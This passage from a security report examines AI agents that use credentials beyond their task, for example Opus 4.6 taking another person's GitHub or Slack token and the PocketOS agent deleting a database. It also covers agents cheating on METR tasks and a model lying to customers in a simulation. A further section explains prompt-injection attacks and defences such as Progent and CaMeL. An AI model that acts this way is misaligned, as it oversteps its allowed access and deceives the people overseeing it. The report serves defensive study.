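Anthropic had seen the same model do something similar during testing. The American Bazaar, citing Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Opus 4.6, reports that the model had found and used other people's authentication tokens. *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter*, by Papirus, describes two cases. In one, someone asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but it was not logged in. Instead of asking for a login, it searched the system, found another person's access token and used that. In the other, it had no tool for reading an internal knowledge base, so it used a Slack token it had found on the machine.

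As in the PocketOS incident, the agent in each case had a legitimate task, ran into an access problem and solved it with a credential it found. These examples show that the PocketOS incident was not the only one of its kind, but they don't show how common such incidents are.

The system card's large automated audit does not supply one either. Anthropic had another Claude model conduct and score about 2,400 test conversations for each model it compared. On most core safety measures, Opus 4.6 did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Anthropic warns that its averages do not distinguish rare, severe behaviour from frequent, mild behaviour. A model that deleted a database once in 2,400 conversations could still have a good average. The audit also tested for intent to sabotage users' work, whereas PocketOS's agent was apparently trying to finish the job.

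Several research groups have since built tests for this gap between harmful intent and harmless work:

| Study | What the agent has to do | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| *Overeager Coding Agents* | An ordinary, harmless task | Any action outside the task |
| *ScopeBench* | A security check with stated limits | Crossing a limit to get the result |
| *Knowing When to Stop* | Repair some code | Reading protected credentials or tampering with tests |
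| *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* | Coding tasks with and without a file of rules | Using access that the task does not allow |

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) is the closest to PocketOS because nothing in its tasks is malicious. In one test, a folder contains rubbish and a backup of important credentials, whose name, `.env.old`, makes it look disposable. The agent passes if it deletes only the rubbish. The paper points out that ordinary coding tests check only the finished code, so they would give full marks to an agent that destroyed production credentials while completing its task.

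*ScopeBench* (2026) puts agents under more pressure to break rules. In each of its 30 tasks, the agent must confirm a security weakness for a client and is told what it may not touch. The proof is in the off-limits area, so the agent can succeed only by breaking the rules. Five tasks involve logins and roles, including one about reusing credentials the agent finds. The pilot has 2,160 runs, with three for each combination of task, wording and model. Putting the proof off limits makes violations easy to recognize, but it probably produces more of them than everyday work would, because most real tasks have a permitted solution.

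*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counts a request as unsafe if it tries to read a known credential store, such as a private key or the file where Amazon's tools keep their passwords. A program can apply this clear rule to thousands of runs, but it might have missed the PocketOS case, where the token was in a file unrelated to credentials. Counts based on lists of known credential stores are therefore likely to be too low.

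*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, with a separate gate that could refuse forbidden requests. In all five runs without a rules file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, it tried to use the token once, and the gate stopped it.

Written rules made a large difference to that agent but weren't completely reliable. This fits PocketOS, where the agent had rules and deleted the volume anyway. It also means the PocketOS failure doesn't prove such rules useless, since a company with rules may avoid many incidents that nobody hears about.

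More reassuringly, agents in the same study stopped and reported the problem in 44 of 45 runs when the permitted way of doing a task was blocked. Opus 4.6 had done the opposite in Anthropic's GitHub example. The samples are too small to show which behaviour is typical. In one group, an agent attempted the forbidden request in 1 of 15 runs, and the gate refused it. Given the study's margin of error, the true rate of such attempts could be as high as 32%.

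METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, often in elaborate ways that it thinks people would not consider. 80,000 Hours attributes this to training, which rewards models for appearing to solve a problem by any means they can find.

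METR found cheating on its hardest test tasks, which differs from using someone's token during routine work, as PocketOS's agent did. But a routine task can become hard in the same sense as soon as a password fails. After Opus 4.6 lied to customers and fixed prices in a simulated vending business, Anthropic also advised developers to be more careful than with earlier models about telling it to maximize a single measure of success.

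Even a low rate would matter to a company that uses agents heavily. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent meets an access problem in one task out of 50, and in one of every 100 such cases it looks for another credential and uses it, which makes one task in 5,000. This would happen about once every 16 months to a developer who gives an agent ten tasks a day, but about every two and a half days at a company with 200 such developers. Most of those cases would do no damage, because the credential would be too weak or the action harmless, so the company might well not notice them until an agent found a token like the one at PocketOS.

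## Least privilege for old keys and for AI agents

PocketOS could have checked what its domain token allowed on any day before April 24, because the token's authority never changed. An old Maps key was harder to audit because its access could change. A check in 2022 would have found no access to Gemini, and the owner would have had to repeat it after a colleague enabled Gemini. So an audit of old credentials has to cover what each one can do today, and the owner has to know when to repeat it.

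### Auditing old credentials

A basic audit has six steps:

1. List every credential, including those that nobody remembers creating.
2. Work out which services and actions each one can reach today.
3. Compare the result with the purpose its creator recorded. If there is no record, ask whoever uses it.
4. Check when a program last used it, and for what.
5. Restrict it to its purpose or replace it.
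6. Repeat the audit when the provider adds a service or a colleague enables one.

P is the set of actions that the purpose requires. Step 3 is to look for actions in A(t), the credential's effective authority, that are not in P. Once the owner has narrowed the rules to P, most later audits of that credential will be quick, unless the credential allows an action whose effect can grow, such as sending a message to a chatbot.

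In this example, the bicycle shop now sells online and has these four credentials. The build server is a computer that tests the website's code and publishes new versions.

| Credential | Recorded purpose | What it can do today | Last use | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public map key | Show the way to the shop | Call any service in the project that accepts such keys | Today, for maps | Restrict it to maps |
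| Build-server key | Upload new versions of the website | Change or delete every stored file, and run any AI model | Yesterday, for uploads | Replace it with a key that can only upload the website |
| Chatbot integration | Answer questions about opening hours | Send messages to an agent that can issue refunds | An hour ago | Remove the agent's refund tool |
| Agent's token | Edit product descriptions | Everything the employee who created it can do | This morning, for descriptions | Give the agent its own account |

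The map key is the easiest. According to Yankulin, Google's Asset Inventory lists all the keys in an organization, though it mixes deleted keys with live ones. A separate usage metric counts each key's requests by service. If it shows only map requests, the owner can restrict the key to Maps without replacing it, so nobody has to edit the website. She should also restrict it to the shop's web address. But Google allows only one type of application restriction per key, so if the shop's Android app uses the same key, the app's map will stop working unless the app gets its own key.

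For a company with hundreds of projects, Leon suggests first finding the projects where someone has enabled Gemini, then the keys that can call it, and then which of those keys are public. He would check the oldest keys first, because developers probably published them when Google still said keys weren't secrets. Gemini no longer accepts unrestricted standard keys, but the same order would work for a future service that accepts them.

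The build-server key's log contains no requests to models. That is a good reason to remove the permission, but it doesn't prove that nobody needs it. A program that rewrites the product catalogue every January would not appear in a log of the past 90 days. Deleting a key that looks unused carries the same risk. Yankulin reassures owners that they can restore a deleted Google key for 30 days, but a yearly job might not fail until long after that.

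For the chatbot, steps 2 and 3 could easily miss the problem because the integration has, and needs, permission to send messages. To find the refunds, someone has to follow a message through the system and list everything it can cause.

Even with its new account, the agent could still use other credentials on its computer, such as the build-server key, so someone also has to search for those.

### What the providers' tools miss

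Cloud providers offer tools for step 2. For example, Google's Policy Analyzer can list who may read a given table, and AWS records when an identity last tried to use each service.

Google's Policy Analyzer covers only principals, so it misses standard Google keys, which don't identify one. It also examines only policies that grant access, so after an administrator writes a deny policy against MCP tools, the results may still show access that agents no longer have. AWS's record of access attempts includes those that AWS refused, so a recent date doesn't prove that a permission works.

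A scanner can test a key instead of calculating its permissions. Truffle Security's TruffleHog searches code and web files for Google keys, then checks whether each one is live and can call Gemini. This catches cases where the owner has misunderstood the rules, but only for services the scanner is built to test. Neither kind of tool would show the bicycle shop that its chatbot can now issue refunds.

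Deciding when to repeat the audit is also hard. NIST's catalogue of security controls tells organizations to review privileges at an interval they choose. But if the shop audits its keys every January and an employee enables a new service in February, a public key could have access to it for eleven months. Reviewing keys whenever a service is enabled would be better. Google could help, because it knows which keys a project has and could display them when someone clicks "enable", before the service starts. Leon wanted Google to go further and notify the owners of keys already affected, though he called that "a monumental task."

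### Permissions for one task at a time

An audit compares a credential's permissions with its purpose, but a general-purpose agent's purpose changes with each request. An assistant may need to send email on Monday and only read it on Tuesday. If it can do both all week, instructions hidden in one of Tuesday's messages could make it forward the whole mailbox.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, illustrates "excessive agency" with a similar case in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. An assistant that only needs to summarize incoming mail has an extension that can also send messages. OWASP suggests using an extension that can't send mail, granting a read-only OAuth scope, or requiring the user to press "send". The first two are safer for a summarizer because they don't rely on the user catching a bad message.

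Least privilege for an AI agent requires more than restricting its list of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also applies it to whether the current step needs a tool, to details such as the recipient or amount, to how much data the tool returns, and to what the agent may delegate to another agent. A bookkeeping agent might only need permission to pay one supplier's $300 invoice, which is much narrower than permission to make payments in general.

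Agents do not reliably choose the less privileged tool on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that agents choose overly powerful tools more often after a temporary failure. That resembles the PocketOS incident, where a credential problem came just before the deletion.

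One response is to teach the agent to use no more privilege than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries both instructing and training the agent to retry a failed tool before moving to a more powerful one. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) also uses training. A program that the model cannot see calculates how much authority each proposed action involves, and the training penalizes only the authority beyond what the task needs. These methods should reduce accidents, but a guarantee about any given request requires something outside the model that can refuse it.

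### How Progent controls an agent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every tool call against a policy. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The system works as follows:

1. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, before anyone else's text can influence it. The policy allows the agent only to search for Alice's email.
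2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack. The policy-writing model proposes letting the agent read email, look up the user's Slack name and post there.
3. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, compares the old and new policies. The new one allows more, so it needs approval.
4. The lookup returns the name "alice". The model proposes that the agent may post only to her. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
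5. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

If the hidden instruction also fooled the policy-writing model, it might propose a rule that allows sending email. The solver would recognize the rule as an expansion and ask for approval. Write A(P) for the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect without approval only if

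A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It keeps the agent's permissions from growing silently during a task, much as an activation step does for an account.

They tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of everyday tasks combined with prompt injections. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Test | Agent's model | Without Progent | With Progent |
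|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the attack success rates for newer models without a defense may be quite different. Still, Progent reduced successful attacks by more than 90% even for the two models that already resisted most attacks without it.

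In the main tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a user who accepts everything, so the solver's guarantee does not explain these results. The protection must have come from the policy-writing model, which rarely proposed a rule that helped the attacker. Its first policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The guarantee becomes useful when someone is prepared to refuse an expansion. Automatically refusing all expansions gave somewhat better security than accepting them all, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

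Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones. Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

Narrow permissions can prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work. Progent largely avoided this, and agents using it completed about as many tasks on both collections as they did without it. A cruder defence, which removed whole tools before the task began, was worse at both allowing legitimate work and stopping attacks. It sometimes removed a tool the task needed, and an attacker could use any remaining tool without restriction.

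*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that offers stronger guarantees but completes fewer tasks. One model receives only the user's request and turns it into a program. Another reads emails and other untrusted text, but cannot call tools. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks that the program may send it to its intended destination. Agents using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. A bank might accept that difference more readily than someone who wants help planning a holiday.

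Two other approaches narrow permissions as the agent works. AgenTRIM checks in advance what an agent's tools actually do, then filters them at every step. PAuth derives permissions from parts of the user's request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated one may include more than the user intended. The paper also says tests should count the legitimate actions these systems refuse and the work they create for users, because a system that blocks everything could otherwise get a perfect security score.

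All these designs are easiest to apply when an agent has separate tools with clear names. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that agents operating a computer, browser or phone often lack such tools. A rule can forbid a tool called `delete_volume`, but an agent might make the same deletion by clicking on a screen or typing a command. PocketOS's agent sent its deletion as a general web request. Progent's rules can match patterns in such a request, but somebody has to anticipate the many ways of writing it. For an agent like that, the most reliable protection is still a credential that cannot delete the database.

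### An identity for the agent

An agent often uses its owner's credentials. The service then records the agent's actions as the owner's, and the owner can't cut off the agent without changing her own access. A separate account solves both problems and lets an administrator give the agent fewer permissions than any employee has.

But a separate account can recreate Hardy's confused deputy problem. Suppose a company gives its help-desk agent an account that can read every salary, so that it can answer the payroll team's questions. If the agent uses that account to answer everyone, a junior employee can find out what the directors earn by asking it.

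A delegated token avoids this by identifying both the agent and the person it is working for. An internet standard from 2020 for exchanging one token for another, RFC 8693, includes a field for the party that is acting on someone's behalf. The service can then allow only what all the relevant rules permit:

A(user) ∩ A(agent) ∩ T

T is the set of actions the token's scope allows. The junior employee can't see salaries through the agent because she can't see them herself. The payroll manager can, but only if the agent and the token also have that permission.

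Separate identities also allow duties to be separated. In the attack on ServiceNow, the same person could request a new administrator and approve the request. The approval would have offered more protection if it had required a second login that the attacker did not have. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) applies separation of duties to agents. It cites NIST's security control for this and compares its design to imperial China's Three Departments, which divided the drafting, review and execution of policy.

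### Tokens that expire

Delegated tokens usually expire quickly, often within an hour. This helps when someone steals a token and the owner doesn't notice. At METR, the thief used one key for three weeks. With keys that lasted an hour, the thief would have had to return to the researcher's server for each new one, and would have lost access when METR shut the server down.

Giving a token a short life doesn't help much if its permissions are too broad. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds. The thief who supplied Jet Night spent about $2,080 a minute, which would come to almost $125,000 in an hour. Storing a long-lived credential on an agent's computer to obtain new tokens can also undo the benefit, because a thief can steal that credential instead.

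It makes sense to narrow a token's scope first and then shorten its lifetime. Railway's MCP server does some of both. Abdelwahab also describes "restricted" environments, where ordinary team members can start a deployment but cannot read the stored settings or logs. A similar limit would suit an agent that publishes code, since it may need to update the live website but not to read the site's passwords.

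### Asking for more access through MCP

MCP's authorization rules let an agent start with little access and request more when a task requires it. In their November 2025 version, the process works roughly like this:

1. The agent's software contacts a tool server without a token. The server refuses and replies with directions to the login page, and can list the scopes needed.
2. The software requests those scopes, and the user approves them.
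3. If the agent later tries an action that needs more, the server refuses again and names the missing scope.
4. The software asks the user for the additional scope, then tries the action again.

Suppose the bicycle shop connects an agent to its order system. The agent gets permission to read orders, and the shop doesn't have to consider permission for refunds until a customer asks for one. Each token is also valid only for the server it was issued for, and the rules forbid that server from passing it on to another service.

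The rules can't make a server offer narrow scopes, though. If the order system offers only one scope, "manage orders", the employee has to let the agent issue refunds and delete orders just so that it can look up a delivery date. After she approves a refund, the token may also keep the wider scope for as long as it is valid.

MCP servers that run on the user's own computer are another gap, because they normally skip this process and take their credentials from the computer's settings.

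MCP also lets servers attach hints about what a tool does, for example that it only reads data. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use these hints.

### Agents that can buy things

For most people, the first agent that can spend their money will be a personal assistant. OpenAI launched dots, its always-on agents in ChatGPT, in September 2026 for customers of its $100-a-month Pro plan. On December 2 it opened them to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a dot can send email and make purchases without waiting for a request, depending on which accounts the user has connected.

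Dots, which are agents that look for work on their own, are on by default at companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. That doesn't necessarily give a dot access to anything, because it works with the apps that the user chooses to connect. But if a dot can use apps that an employee connected to ChatGPT months ago, those connections are now open to it too.

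The strictest spending control is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on November 13. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card for each purchase and approves it with a check such as a fingerprint. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number.

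ChatGPT Wallet doesn't yet let users give the agent a standing budget, such as $50 a week, to spend without asking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that OpenAI expects users to delegate purchases completely in the future, within limits on spending, product categories or time. Delegating this way would be convenient, but a mistake could cost up to the full budget before the user sees it.

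Wallet started with Pro subscribers in the United States, so many people who received dots on December 2 may not have it. Their dots might still be able to buy through a connected shopping account with a saved card. In that case, the protection depends on other settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels for connected apps:

| Setting | What ChatGPT can do without asking |
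|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing |
| Allow read actions | Read information |
| Allow low-risk actions | Read, and make changes that OpenAI considers low-risk |
| Allow all actions | Anything the app supports |

OpenAI says some actions, such as purchases, may need extra review. The standard account-wide menu doesn't offer "Allow all actions", though individual apps may. The guide covers connected apps in general. Dots also have Custom Rules and a separate check before they act, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

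These settings control when ChatGPT asks the user for approval, not what the connected account can do. A user who sets a shopping app to "Always ask" still has to disconnect the app to remove ChatGPT's access to the account. If a company blocks an app's direct actions, ChatGPT may still be able to read information it has already synced from the app.

### Putting the amount into the payment token

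An agent can hold a credential that lets it spend more than the price shown on the approval screen. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published in September 2025, puts the limit in the payment token. Each token has an "allowance" that specifies a maximum amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time.

If a user buys a $48 bicycle helmet, the token can be used only for that order at that shop, for at most $48. It is a much narrower credential than a saved card, and a thief who copies it can't spend it elsewhere.

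But the token describes the order, which may differ from what the user wanted. If a dishonest product page persuades the agent to put the wrong helmet in the basket, the token will still match the order. Only the user can catch that mistake, by reviewing the items in the order as well as the total.

Constantin reports that Amazon stops AI agents from buying on its site and that United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets. OpenAI is asking shops to recognize Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots. A shop that does so could distinguish ChatGPT's agents from other automated traffic and apply separate rules to them.

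### Do people read what they approve?

Many of these designs end with a person clicking "allow", and people often do so without reading. When Felt and colleagues studied Android's permission screens in 2012, only 17% of participants paid attention to them while installing an app. An agent may ask for permission many times a day, so its users will probably pay even less attention.

Progent achieved its perfect result with human review, but the reviewer's job was to examine each policy and remove inappropriate rules. Most users won't do that after they have already answered dozens of prompts that day. The result shows that the prompts contained enough information for a careful reviewer to stop the attacks, but not that ordinary users would have stopped them.

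Asking users for approval less often should help. In Progent's tests, only 6% of policy changes were expansions that needed approval. If an agent does ten tasks a day and each leads to five policy changes, its user would see about three prompts a day, compared with dozens if every tool call needed approval.

Companies are also trying to reserve permission prompts for riskier actions. In Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, a user can permanently allow actions on a website, but Claude will still ask before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorization. Asking before granting an authorization is especially useful because an agent that could approve new access for itself could escape its other limits.

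Software can also review the requests. ChatGPT's desktop app offers this for access beyond the agent's workspace, though OpenAI warns that the automatic reviewer can make mistakes. Boredom doesn't affect it as it does human reviewers, but an attacker who finds wording that gets past it can use the same wording on every customer.

A company could measure how well its staff review requests by occasionally inserting a harmless but clearly inappropriate one, such as a calendar agent asking to read payroll, and counting how many people approve it. If most do, the company should remove that permission from the agent altogether.
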